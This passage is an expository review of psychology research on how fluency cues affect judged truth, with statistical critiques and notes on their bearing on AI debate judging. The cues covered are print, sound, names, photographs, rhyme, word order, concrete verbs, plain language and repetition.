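Small samples can make a weak effect look strong. Suppose the true within-person effect is 0.13 and a researcher tests 50 people. The study has about a one-in-seven chance of producing a significant result. To be significant, the observed effect must be at least 0.28, more than twice the true size. If journals publish only the significant studies, readers will see a set of experiments that all exaggerate the effect. This publication bias can arise even if no experiment contains a mistake. It would also make large, preregistered replications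 look like failures even when a very small effect exists.

### Accents, sound quality and names

In 2010, Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar used speech to test the same idea. They asked people to listen to trivia statements and mark how true each one was on a 14-centimetre line. They told the listeners that the speakers were only reading out what the experimenter had written, so an accent was no clue to the speaker's knowledge. Statements read by native speakers received an average mark of about 7.5, compared with about 6.9 for those read by speakers with foreign accents.

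Later researchers have struggled to repeat this finding. Souza and Markman found no effect of accent in 2013, and neither did Stocker in a Swiss study in 2017. A reliable effect would still be hard to interpret, because prejudice against foreigners could make listeners believe them less even when their speech is easy to follow.

Varying the sound quality of a recording avoids that problem because the speaker stays the same. In 2018, Eryn Newman and Norbert Schwarz played people scientific talks and radio interviews with good or poor sound. Listeners thought less of both the research and the researcher when the sound was poor. They were rating quality and competence, though, and someone can think a talk is bad without thinking its claims are false.

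In an earlier study, from 2014, Newman and other colleagues found that participants were more inclined to believe a claim when it was attributed to someone whose name was easy to pronounce. As Schwarz notes, which words are hard to pronounce depends on the reader's native language, so the same name could make a claim more believable to one audience than to another.

Related work on risk shows that such findings can depend heavily on the names chosen. Song and Schwarz reported in 2009 that people thought invented food additives were more dangerous when their names were hard to pronounce. Bahník and Vranka did not find this effect with new sets of names in 2017. The original easy and hard names may have differed in something besides ease, such as their resemblance to real words. Even with hundreds of participants, a study that uses only a handful of names provides limited evidence about hard-to-pronounce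 names in general.

### Hard-to-read print and careful thinking

Difficult text might improve readers' judgment by making them slow down. Adam Alter and colleagues reported evidence for this in 2007. They gave 40 students three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Of the students who read the puzzles in clear print, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in hard-to-read print.

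Larger tests did not reproduce the finding. In 2015, Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues combined data from the original experiment and 16 attempts to repeat it, covering more than 7,000 people. The difficult font made people slightly slower but had no effect on how many puzzles they solved. The researchers also looked for a benefit among people of different ability and in different settings, and found none.

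People can change how they use print contrast when they think carefully. In *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement*, Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016) asked some participants for their first intuition and others for a careful, accurate answer. Some participants in each group also had to remember a string of letters while judging the statements, which left them less attention for the task. Those who were asked to be careful and had no letters to remember reversed the usual contrast effect, rating low-contrast statements as truer. In a matching experiment with repetition, the same conditions only reduced the repetition effect.

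This reversal replaces one bias with another, because faint print is no better evidence of truth than clear print. Careful readers may have noticed the contrast, suspected that it was influencing them and overcorrected. The result suggests that someone judging a long argument with full attention may respond to print differently from someone rating trivia quickly.

### Photographs that provide no evidence

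A picture can make a claim more believable even when it has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Researchers call this truthiness, after the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for truth that comes from the gut. *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015) reports eight experiments on the effect. One claim, "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches", appeared with a photograph of macadamia nuts, an unrelated photograph of a rubbish bin or no photograph, and neither photograph could help anyone work out whether the claim was true.

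In the first three experiments, everyone saw some claims with related photographs, some with unrelated photographs and some with none. In the fifth and sixth, each person saw claims without photographs and claims with only one of the two kinds of photograph. In the last two, each person saw only one of the three types of claim, so nobody could compare claims with and without photographs.

Newman and colleagues used a statistic called C to measure the bias towards answering "true", as distinct from accuracy. Its units are standard deviations of the random variation in people's impressions. The table gives the change in this bias compared with claims without a photograph, with 95% confidence intervals. Positive numbers mean more "true" answers.

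| Experiments | People | Items each person saw | Related photograph | Unrelated photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 628 | Both kinds of photograph, and none | 0.16 (0.09 to 0.23) | 0.00 (−0.07 to 0.08) |
| 5 and 6 | 381 | One kind of photograph, and none | 0.17 (0.10 to 0.25) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.03) |
| 7 and 8 | 602 | Only one kind of item | −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.07) | −0.06 (−0.14 to 0.02) |

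A change of 0.16 in C would raise the share of "true" answers from 50% to about 56%. The real change was probably a little smaller, because each person in the first three experiments judged only eight claims of each kind, and C tends to exaggerate differences when it is based on so few answers.

In the fourth experiment, 65 students in a British laboratory rated 87 false claims on a scale from 1 to 9. A related photograph raised the average rating by about 0.2 points, from 5.06 with no photograph to 5.25. The average with an unrelated photograph was 5.11. Students took about 0.3 seconds longer to answer when there was a photograph, whether or not it was related to the claim, so they were not simply ignoring the unrelated ones.

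Newman and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of related pictures. A picture of macadamia nuts may make it easier to think about nuts and trees, and readers may take this ease as a sign that the claim is true. Alternatively, readers may search the picture for support. One person, thinking aloud, said that the nuts "kind of look like peaches" and decided that the claim was probably true. That person was relying on a reason, though a bad one, rather than on a feeling of ease. Both processes could happen at once, and the experiments don't separate them.

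### Why comparison matters

The effect of photographs was no longer detectable when each person saw only one kind of item. The confidence interval for related photographs in the last two experiments has an upper limit of 0.07, below the lower limits of 0.09 and 0.10 in the experiments with mixed items. A small effect is still possible, but one as large as in the mixed lists is unlikely.

Newman and colleagues attribute this to surprise at how easy a claim is to process, an explanation others have given for the effect of repetition. People form an expectation from the claims without pictures, and a claim with a helpful picture then feels easier than they expected. If every claim has a picture, the ease no longer surprises them.

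People may still notice ease when everything is easy. In a study of how readily people could think of arguments for or against online voting, Wänke and Hansen found that participants rated the task as equally easy whether or not they had expected it to be easy. Their opinions changed only when the ease or difficulty was unexpected. This suggests that comparison affects how people use the feeling rather than how strong it is.

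How people use the answer scale may also matter. Suppose pictures make every claim in a quiz seem a little more plausible, but participants expect about half the claims to be true. They may become stricter and still call about half of them true, which would hide the effect of the pictures. In a mixed list, participants apply the same standard to claims with and without pictures, so the difference shows. The photograph experiments can't distinguish this explanation from one based on surprise.

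Either way, a judge who hears two sides is in a situation closer to the mixed list, because the judge can compare both arguments. If only one debater adds a relevant picture, the judge sees one illustrated claim and one plain one.

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the possible advantage. Suppose a judge finds two opposing claims equally likely, and a picture adds 0.16 standard deviations to the plausibility of one of them. If the judge's impressions of the two claims vary independently and by the same amount, the difference between them varies √2 times as much as either one. The illustrated claim would then win with probability

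Φ(0.16 / √2) ≈ 54.5%,

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. The picture would change between four and five verdicts in every hundred close cases. This assumes that a result from single trivia claims carries over to a direct choice between two arguments, which Newman and colleagues did not test. When the evidence clearly favours one side, the same push would change fewer verdicts.

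The people running a debate can remove most differences in how the two sides look and sound. They can show both sides in the same font and colours, leave out names and pictures, and use text or a single synthetic voice. Wording is harder to standardise because changing a debater's words can also change its argument.

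## Experiments on how a claim is worded

Psychologists have tested whether rhyme, reversed word order, concrete verbs and plain language make claims more believable. These effects are harder to isolate than the effect of how a claim is printed, because replacing a word may also change what the sentence means or how natural it sounds.

### Rhyming sayings

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh's rhyme experiment used three versions of each of 30 unfamiliar sayings: the rhyming original ("Woes unite foes"), one with the first rhyming word replaced ("Misfortunes unite foes"), and one with the second replaced ("Woes unite enemies"). Each of the 60 students read one version of every saying, with ten sayings in each version. They rated each saying from 1 to 9 for how easy it was to understand and how accurately it described human behaviour.

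| Average rating | Rhyming original | First rhyming word replaced | Second rhyming word replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.38 | 5.15 | 5.33 |
| Comprehensibility | 7.06 | 6.83 | 7.11 |

The rhyming versions were rated 1.14 points more accurate than the average of the other two, a difference of 14% of the scale's range. In the experiments by Vogel and colleagues, replacing very faint print with readable print changed truth ratings by at most 5% of the scale.

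Sayings may be unusually open to this kind of influence because they are vaguer than, for example, a claim about the length of a river. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh point out that it is hard to say what would make "Woes unite foes" true. The enemies might have to become friends, or they might only have to stop fighting.

In The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*, Jessica Love, who has a doctorate in cognitive psychology, called the effect "about as small as an effect can be and still be reliable". That describes the gap of 1.14 points poorly, but it fits one of the significance tests. To check whether the result would hold for other sayings, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh compared the rhyming and altered versions across the 30 items and obtained an F of 3.91. They report this as significant at the 5% level, although the usual threshold for a test of that size is about 4.01.

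However, the printed figures are inconsistent. Given the three averages and the overall test results, the F for that comparison should be about 9.4, and the matching F across students should be about 18 rather than the reported 7.54. Even these higher values imply that the benefit of rhyme varied between students with a spread of about two points, which is surprisingly wide given that each student's averages rest on ten or twenty ratings. The experiment is therefore better evidence that rhyme raised the ratings than of how much it raised them.

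### What the edits changed

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh list every version in their appendix, and some rewordings clearly changed the meaning, although their pilot readers saw no difference. "Variety prevents satiety" became "Variety prevents complacency", but someone can be tired of a thing without being complacent about it. "Need makes for greed" became "Urgency makes for greed", and another saying's description of poor people changed from "rich in ambition" to "rich in desire".

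Other edits kept the meaning but made the wording clumsy. Few English speakers would say "Great spenders are bad loaners". "Where there is no foundation, there are no fruits" mixes a building with a plant, whereas the original mentioned roots and fruits. Some edits spoiled the rhythm, as when "a garden full of weeds" became "a garden overgrown". A few probably helped. For example, "Men should first thrive before they marry" is easier for a modern reader than the original, which ends in "wive".

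Some of the originals also resemble famous sayings. "Ninety percent of inspiration is perspiration" is close to a remark about genius that people usually credit to Thomas Edison. The pilot readers could not recall seeing the exact wording, but resembling a familiar saying might still make an original more believable, and replacing "perspiration" with "sweat" weakens the resemblance.

The comprehensibility ratings suggest that the edits did not make the sayings harder to understand. But readers may still trust a clear sentence less if it sounds wrong.

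### A control for editing, and a warning

In a follow-up, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), McGlone and Tofighbakhsh tested whether readers simply dislike edited sayings. If so, editing should make sayings less credible whether or not they originally rhymed. According to Tonković and Marković's *Bez alata nema posla. Efekt rime u izrekama* (2025), the researchers edited both rhyming sayings and sayings that had never rhymed, changing "Fools live poor to die rich", which doesn't rhyme, to "Fools live poor to die wealthy". Only the sayings that had lost a rhyme became less credible.

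The follow-up also tested the effect of warning some participants to judge what each saying claimed and set aside its poetic qualities. The warning included an explanation that a sentence can be poetic or accurate without being both. According to the abstract of *Birds of a feather*, this reduced the advantage of the rhyming sayings, but Tonković and Marković report in their summary that the effect did not appear in the warned group.

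If a sentence or two of advice can weaken the effect of rhyme, readers must be able to separate sound from content when they try. This fits the first experiment, in which every student denied that rhyming sayings are more accurate. Since they did not believe in judging sayings by rhyme, they had no reason to resist giving it up.

### The Croatian replication

Independent tests of rhyme are rare. Tonković and Marković knew of only three earlier studies that directly examined the effect of rhyme on judged accuracy, two of them by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh. In the third, from 2013, Petra Filkuková and Sven Hroar Klempe found that people rated rhyming advertising slogans more convincing and credible than non-rhyming versions. Tonković and Marković's experiment appears to be the only independent replication with sayings.

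In an online experiment, 153 participants aged 18 to 25 rated how true each of 50 little-known Croatian sayings was, on a scale from 1 to 7. Twenty-three of the sayings rhymed. Everyone saw half of the sayings in their original form and half in an edited form. One group also read a one-sentence instruction, in bold type, to focus only on the meaning of each saying and not on its poetic or stylistic features.

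| Instruction | Rhyming sayings, original | Rhyming sayings, rhyme removed | Non-rhyming sayings, original | Non-rhyming sayings, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.28 | 5.04 | 4.96 | 4.96 |
| Focus on meaning | 5.19 | 5.10 | 4.93 | 4.93 |

Removing the rhyme from a saying lowered its ratings, while editing sayings that had never rhymed made no difference. Across both groups, the difference between rhyming sayings and their edited versions had a dz of about 0.25. With the standard instruction, the difference was 0.24 points, or 4% of the scale, compared with 14% in the American experiment.

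The control sayings make it unlikely that readers were just reacting to edited text, though some of the edits to rhyming sayings were harsher than others. For example, in "Kad je volje i zlo ide na bolje" (roughly, "where there is a will, even bad things get better"), the researchers replaced the word for "will" with "motivacije" ("motivation"), which sounds modern in an old proverb. The analysis treated the 23 rhyming sayings as fixed, so it does not directly estimate how well the result would carry over to other rhyming sayings.

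The rhyme gap was 0.24 points without the instruction to focus on meaning and 0.09 with it. Tonković and Marković conclude that the effect survived the instruction, because the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the 0.15-point reduction, calculated from the reported test, runs from about −0.13 to 0.43. The sample of 153 people was therefore too small to tell whether the instruction did nothing or could have removed the whole effect.

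They also suggest that their instruction might have been weaker than the original American warning because it was a single sentence that people read for themselves online. The American warning was longer, and an experimenter read it aloud to psychology students. A stronger test would vary how much the instructions explain, from a brief reminder to a full account of the rhyme effect.

### Reversed word order

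Antimetabole is a pattern in which the second half of a statement repeats the words of the first half in reverse order, as in "All for one, one for all". In *Beauty and truth, truth and beauty*, Kara-Yakoubian, Walker and colleagues tested whether this pattern makes statements seem more accurate.

In *Expressions such as “all for one, one for all” are perceived as more accurate*, Kara-Yakoubian (2022) explains that for most of the experiments, the researchers replaced words in the expressions with synonyms to break their pattern. For example, "It's nice to be important, but it's more important to be nice" became "It's nice to be important, but it's more critical to be kind". The researchers kept only pairs that pilot participants found unfamiliar and judged to mean the same thing.

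The table gives the average accuracy ratings. The first experiment used a nine-point scale, and the second and third used a seven-point one. The last column gives the gap divided by the spread of the ratings.

| Experiment | People | Pairs | Reversed order | Paraphrase | Gap | Gap divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 18 | 6.28 | 6.08 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 206 | 25 | 5.04 | 5.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
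| 3 | 205 | 30 | 4.76 | 4.69 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 186 | 37 | 4.85 | 4.71 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The difference was statistically significant in every experiment except the second. With about 200 people each rating many statements, even a very small shift can be statistically significant. The spreads, between about 1.6 and 2.2 points, are what one would expect for single ratings, so the last column roughly indicates the effect on one judgment. If a reader would otherwise call a statement accurate half the time, reversed word order would raise that to between 51% and 54%.

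The third experiment found a gap of only 0.07 points, though it should have produced the largest gap. The researchers rewrote half of each statement instead of swapping a word or two, so "Little things make perfection, but perfection is no little thing" became "Small details make flawless results, but perfection is no little thing". This removes the pattern more completely and also makes the sentence less coherent, because "perfection" in the second half no longer refers to anything in the first. A gap this small means either that the pattern matters very little or that the effect depends heavily on which statements the researchers choose.

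Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues ran the fourth experiment in a laboratory to measure response times. People took about 12% longer to respond to the paraphrases than to the reversed statements, and this difference partly accounted for the difference in accuracy ratings. The researchers take speed as a sign of processing fluency. The link is plausible, since a reader who has just read "important" and "nice" will read them faster the second time. But people may also respond quickly because they already agree with a statement.

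As with rhyme, most participants said that poetic language does not make a statement more accurate. Their ratings nevertheless favoured it slightly.

### Concrete verbs

Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke reported in 2010 that people believed trivia more when it contained a concrete verb. One of their false statements read "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" in its concrete version and "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens" in its abstract one. They drew on the linguistic category model, which classifies words by how much interpretation they need. "A punches B" describes a single visible event, while "A hurts B" could describe many. A concrete verb is supposed to bring to mind a vivid picture that seems easy to verify.

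Hansen and Wänke's first experiment tested 46 students at the University of Basel and found an effect size of dz = 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.78). Other researchers later applied the finding to political persuasion and eyewitness testimony. Henderson and colleagues point out that nobody had independently replicated it when they planned their registered report.

The researchers worked with Hansen to translate the original 52 statements. Four trained student raters, who did not know the hypothesis, then scored each version from 1 (most concrete) to 4 (most abstract). The concrete versions averaged 1.67 and the abstract ones 3.27, so the two sets differed as intended. The researchers ran the experiment on paper with students in Britain and the United States, and then online with a broader group of adults.

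| | Hansen and Wänke | Henderson, on paper | Henderson, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 46 | 246 | 220 |
| Concrete average (1 to 6) | – | 3.57 | 3.66 |
| Abstract average (1 to 6) | – | 3.54 | 3.63 |
| dz | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The difference was 0.03 points in both new experiments, and neither result was statistically significant. Concrete wording would change about one in a hundred finely balanced verdicts, estimated by the same method used earlier for print contrast. In a later check, Henderson and colleagues found that people rated true statements less than 0.2 points higher than false ones. People's slight ability to tell true statements from false ones may have influenced the ratings more than the wording did.

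### Ruling out a large effect

A nonsignificant result may only mean that the study was too small. Henderson and colleagues therefore planned for at least 210 usable participants in each experiment, enough for a 95% chance of detecting a dz of 0.228, which is less than half the original effect. They then checked whether the upper limit of the confidence interval fell below 0.228. If it did, they could conclude that any real effect was probably smaller.

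The published upper limits were 0.18 on paper and 0.22 online, so both experiments passed, though the online one did so only narrowly. The article labels its intervals as 95%, but their widths match 90% intervals. The researchers needed a one-sided test at the 5% level, and the upper limit of a 90% interval is correct for that test. An ordinary 95% interval for the online experiment would extend to about 0.24.

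Henderson and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the observed data are under two hypotheses. In the data collected on paper, the results were 3.45 times as probable if concrete wording had no effect as they were under the alternative hypothesis. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should then be 78% confident that there was no effect. In the online data, the ratio was 1.95, which only slightly favours no effect.

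These ratios depend on what the alternative hypothesis predicts. Henderson and colleagues describe it as a distribution centred on the original effect size, but the setting they report and the values they obtained match one centred on zero, which allows for small effects in either direction as well as large ones. That alternative is hard to distinguish from no effect, so the ratios are modest. The evidence against a true dz of 0.48 is overwhelming, because an average as low as 0.08 from 246 people would then be extremely unlikely.

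The average dz across the two experiments, weighted by their size, is about 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.18. Concrete wording may therefore have a very small effect or none. If the true dz is 0.09, a study with 46 people would have about a one-in-ten chance of a significant result, and a significant result in the expected direction would require an observed dz of at least 0.30.

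Henderson (2021), in *Dispelling illusions of truth*, finds "considerable cause to doubt the existence" of the concreteness effect and takes this as a reason to be sceptical about other effects of subtle changes in presentation. That scepticism is a reasonable starting point, but each effect needs its own test. Rhyme is much more noticeable than the difference between "wrote" and "is by", so readers could respond to rhyme but not to that difference.

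### The point about psychological distance

While reviewing the replication plan, Hansen noted that some of the original trivia concerned places and people close to Switzerland. These subjects might feel remote to British or American readers, which could cancel out the benefit of concrete wording. The concern drew on another of the 2010 experiments, in which people believed concrete statements more when they appeared in the foreground of a landscape photograph and abstract statements more when they appeared in the background. Hansen and Wänke proposed that concrete language suits things that feel near and abstract language suits things that feel far away.

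Hansen's account predicts that concrete wording will make statements seem truer when their topics are nearby and less true when they are distant. Henderson and colleagues wrote replacement statements about local topics, 8 for the British participants and 18 for the Americans. For example, a statement about the number of bridges in Hamburg became one about the number of surveillance cameras in London.

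On paper, concrete wording raised ratings by 0.06 points for nearby subjects and by 0.02 for distant ones. Online, it raised them by 0.05 and 0.06, respectively. None of these differences supports the prediction, and using the local statements in the main analysis left the results almost unchanged. Henderson and colleagues also reanalysed the data from the first Swiss experiment and again did not find the predicted effect of distance.

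The replication differed from the original in other ways, such as the language and the number of statements. If one of those differences explains the failure, the effect is too fragile to help a persuader much, since a persuader can't choose the judge's nationality or the length of the questionnaire.

### Plain and complicated wording

Plain wording can affect how true a message seems, what readers think of the writer, and how well they understand the message. An experiment may find an effect on one of these and no effect, or the opposite effect, on another.

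Evidence is mixed on whether simpler wording makes a claim more believable. In some experiments, readers judged statements made of short words to be more credible than similar statements made of long ones, and ease of understanding accounted for the difference. Lux, Schnep and colleagues compared a complex and a simple scientific message and report in *EASP Seedcorn Grant Report* that, overall, the complex version did not reduce trust in the message, trust in science or willingness to follow the advice. Only people with a strong tendency to believe in conspiracies reacted badly to it, apparently because it made them feel excluded. This finding was exploratory, so a new study needs to confirm it.

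Technical terms can make an explanation harder to follow, but they may also suggest that the writer is an expert. Several studies have found that, under some conditions, people consider an explanation more satisfying when it contains scientific jargon. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (2025) reports that jargon did not make a source seem less credible or less expert, but that readers thought a scientist who avoided it had more integrity and goodwill.

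In the same study, processing fluency mediated the credibility ratings, meaning it statistically linked jargon to how credible people found the source. Such a link can exist even when jargon makes no overall difference to credibility. Jargon might lower credibility by making a text harder to read and raise it by making the writer seem knowledgeable, and the two effects could cancel out. An AI debater that writes in plain words would then gain credibility by being easier to read but lose some by seeming less knowledgeable.

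### Sounding intelligent

In experiments Daniel Oppenheimer published in 2006, readers judged authors less intelligent when their text was needlessly complicated. He made some of the complicated versions by replacing ordinary words with longer synonyms from a thesaurus. Synonyms chosen this way may not fit the sentence, so readers could have been reacting to poor writing as well as to longer words.

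David Markowitz found that people who read simple summaries of scientific papers considered the scientists more credible and trustworthy, but less intelligent, than people who read professional summaries did. He used two summaries of each of five papers, one from the journal *PNAS* and one by the language model GPT-4. On average, common words made up about 81% of the GPT-4 summaries and 54% of the journal ones. Each participant read summaries of three of the papers, in a randomly chosen version. HackerNoon's *Are AI or Humans More Trustworthy* reprints the details.

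These results are compatible if readers judge complicated writing by whether the complexity seems to serve a purpose. Long words from a thesaurus make an essay pompous, while technical terms in a scientific summary are a normal sign of training. The comparison is limited because Markowitz chose the five pairs that differed most in their use of common words, and because the two summaries of a paper had different authors and did not necessarily contain the same information.

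Neither experiment measured whether readers thought the claims were true. Someone can trust a scientist and still doubt a particular result, or accept a claim from someone they consider unintelligent. In politics, opinions of the speaker and belief in the claim can differ even more. Bischof and Senninger, in *Can Simple Language Affect Voters’ Political Knowledge and Their Beliefs About Politicians?*, propose that simple language signals to voters that a politician is one of "the people". That could win support without changing what anyone believes about a policy, which is a good reason to measure knowledge and attitudes separately, as their experiments were designed to do.

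In more than 30,000 field experiments with The Washington Post and the website Upworthy, readers preferred simpler headlines to more complex ones. But choosing to read an article doesn't mean believing it, and a debate judge has to read both sides however they are worded.

### Understanding the content

The best-supported benefit of plain language is that people understand it better. In 1994, Michael Masson and Mary Anne Waldron found that people without legal training understood contracts rewritten in plain language better than the originals. Their understanding was still limited, partly because the legal ideas were unfamiliar. Markowitz also found that people understood scientific work better after reading the simpler summaries.

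People who read a simplified account of research may trust it more and also overestimate their own ability to judge it, which researchers call the easiness effect. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* examined this risk and found that leaving out jargon does not necessarily make readers overconfident. This is encouraging for debates, where a judge who feels too sure after a clear opening statement might pay less attention to the reply.

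Average belief ratings can't show whether plain wording helps people judge correctly. Suppose someone judges 100 sound arguments and 100 flawed ones. The invented figures below compare complicated wording with two kinds of improvement, one that only makes the text smoother and one that makes the reasoning easier to follow.

| Wording | Sound arguments accepted | Flawed arguments accepted | Total accepted | Correct verdicts |
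|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated | 60 | 50 | 110 | 110 |
| Smoother | 65 | 55 | 120 | 110 |
| Clearer | 70 | 40 | 110 | 130 |

Clearer wording adds 20 correct verdicts but doesn't change overall belief, so a study that measured only average credibility would show no effect. In a study that used only accurate messages, both kinds of wording would increase belief, and researchers could not tell them apart. To do so, they need to write each sound and flawed argument in both plain and complicated language without changing its content, then count how often people reach the right verdict.

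## Meta-analyses and follow-up studies of size, duration and limits

Psychologists have measured the effect of repetition on belief far more often than the effects of rhyme, print or concrete wording. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026), by Steeven Ye, Grégoire Borst and colleagues, combined the results of 182 studies of repetition, while only a few studies have tested rhyme. Research on repetition is therefore the best available evidence on how large a fluency effect can be, how long it lasts and what prevents it.

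Repetition is also easier to study, because researchers can show everyone the same sentence and choose at random who sees it twice, without altering the wording or the print.

### Repetition as a benchmark

The size of the repetition effect is a useful benchmark for other cues, but not an estimate of their effects. Someone who reads a sentence for the second time may recognise it, find its subject familiar, or already have links in memory between the things it mentions. A clear font or a rhyme does not provide any of these on first reading. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, caution that measures of fluency in repetition experiments may include all three influences.

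Results from paraphrases also suggest that repetition does not work mainly by making the words easier to see. If it did, repeating a claim in new words should have a weaker effect than repeating it word for word. Ye and colleagues found no sign of this, although only 16 of their results came from paraphrases.

Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, looked at 17 studies of repetition published since 2010 that used six- or seven-point scales. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.45 points on average, with individual results from 0.13 to 1.30. Readable print, concrete verbs and, in the Croatian experiment, rhyme all had effects below 0.25 points on scales of similar length.

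### The average effect

Ye and colleagues collected 366 effect sizes from 31,184 people, in research dating from 1977 to 2025. The average effect was g = 0.57, according to the *Supplementary Information* to their review. Correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects than big ones (small-study effects) reduced the average to 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.44.

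Small-study effects can be a sign of publication bias. Ye and colleagues corrected for them using PEESE, a method that fits a line relating the size of each effect to the square of its standard error, a measure of imprecision. The line's value at zero error estimates the effect in an extremely large study. PEESE is less accurate when the true effect varies a lot between studies, as it does here.

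In 2010, Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 earlier studies and found an average effect of d = 0.50 (0.43 to 0.57) when they compared repeated statements with new ones. They did not correct for small-study effects, so their result is more comparable to the later review's uncorrected estimate of 0.57 than to its corrected estimate of 0.37. The two reviews included somewhat different studies, but the lower figure comes from the correction and is not a sign that newer experiments find weaker effects.

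Both teams also had to fill in missing numbers. Ye and colleagues lacked standard deviations for 136 of the 366 effects, and for 282 they lacked the correlation between people's ratings of repeated and new statements. They used the middle of the values other studies had reported. With the lowest and highest values instead, the corrected average ranged from 0.35 to 0.44, so the missing numbers affect the average less than the correction for small studies does.

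### Gaps in the older research

Poor reporting had already led another team to abandon a meta-analysis. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) planned to pool the whole literature on the illusory truth effect, but when they tried their method on a sample of older papers, they could not calculate the effects without "strong, questionable assumptions". They instead produced *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, a searchable catalogue of how researchers have studied the effect.

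The map covers 181 studies from 93 articles, theses and other reports. Only 26% of the studies reported the spread of the relevant ratings, and 49% gave too little information to calculate it. Three of the 93 reports included a replication of someone else's study. Three-quarters of the studies used trivia, more than half tested students, and all the published ones came from 12 Western countries.

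Of the 129 studies that tested for an overall effect of repetition, 124 (96%) reported one. Henderson, Westwood and Simons see this as a possible sign of publication bias, because few psychology experiments are large enough to detect an effect so often. But the success rate is weaker evidence of bias if the effect is large. With a true within-person effect (dz) of 0.5, a study of 60 people would produce a significant result about 97% of the time.

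Registered reports offer a better check. One of them, *The Trajectory of Truth*, found a clear effect in 567 people. Repetition therefore does affect belief, even if the effect is smaller than the published literature suggests.

### Variation between studies

Effects vary widely around the average of 0.37. The figures that Ye and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 0.45 after allowing for chance. If the effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −0.5 and 1.25, and about one in five is below zero. The features that Ye and colleagues recorded, such as the kind of statement and the task, explain about 37% of the variation between studies.

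The table shows the features that mattered most.

| Condition | Average g (95% interval) | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia and other plain statements | 0.41 (0.33 to 0.48) | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 (0.01 to 0.34) | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 (0.20 to 0.73) | 12 |
| People only read or heard the statements at first | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.60) | 73 |
| People first made some other judgment, such as how interesting each one was | 0.42 (0.34 to 0.50) | 213 |
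| People judged whether the statements were true at first | 0.10 (−0.03 to 0.23) | 78 |
| No sign of whether statements were true | 0.43 (0.36 to 0.50) | 287 |
| Statements marked in some way as true | 0.70 (0.51 to 0.88) | 33 |
| Statements marked in some way as false | −0.18 (−0.33 to −0.03) | 40 |

These averages do not adjust for other differences between the studies. When Ye and colleagues adjusted for these, repetition still had less effect on headlines than on plain statements, and less effect when people had judged the statements' truth on first seeing them. Marking statements as false also still reduced the effect. Repetition may affect headlines less because researchers chose many of them for their link to misinformation rather than for being hard to judge as true or false.

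The size of the repetition effect did not detectably depend on whether people read or heard the statements, took part online or in person, or judged true or false ones. Only five effects came from experiments in which each person judged either all repeated or all new statements. Their average was 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is too imprecise to show whether the repetition effect depends on comparing repeated and new statements within a list, as the effect of photographs seems to.

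The effect also depended on how researchers marked statements as false. Ye and colleagues estimate it at 0.27 when a statement carried a label such as "false", and 0.01 when it began with a phrase such as "it is unlikely that". When people received feedback after reading all the statements, repetition made false statements much less believable than new ones (−0.90). The feedback estimate comes from only seven results, and the label estimate from five.

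### How the effect fades

Henderson and colleagues followed the same people for a month in *The Trajectory of Truth*. British adults first sorted 64 obscure trivia statements into topics such as geography or sport, then rated the truth of 16 of them and 16 new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated different sets of 16 repeated and 16 new statements a day, a week and a month later, so each repeated statement appeared in only one test.

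The last column of the table estimates how often people would accept a repeated statement that they would accept half the time if it were new. This is much like the earlier estimate for print contrast.

| Delay | Repeated | New | Difference | Estimated acceptance if repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 | 68% |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 | 61% |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 | 58% |
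| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 54% |

The effect was statistically significant at every delay, but only about a fifth of it remained after a month. The earlier estimate for high-contrast print was just under 53%, so a single reading a month earlier had about the same effect as replacing very faint print with readable print.

Dechêne and colleagues found no link between delay and the size of the effect, but they were mostly comparing separate studies, which differed in participants and tasks as well as delay. Ye and colleagues faced the same problem, and their averages do not fall steadily with delay either: 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after longer. Henderson and colleagues' study is better evidence about delay because it kept the people and the task the same.

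Earlier experiments that varied the delay disagreed. Nadarevic and Erdfelder found no effect after ten minutes but a dz of 0.54 after a week, while Silva, Garcia-Marques and Reber found a dz of 1.34 after a few minutes and 0.76 after a week. Henderson and colleagues found the largest effect immediately, when people should be most aware of the repetition. This counts against one possible explanation for Nadarevic and Erdfelder's ten-minute result, that people discount the ease of reading a statement when they realise they have just read it.

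Few researchers have tested delays of more than a month. In an older study by Brown and Nix, repetition affected ratings of false statements after a week, but not after one or three months.

### Many repetitions

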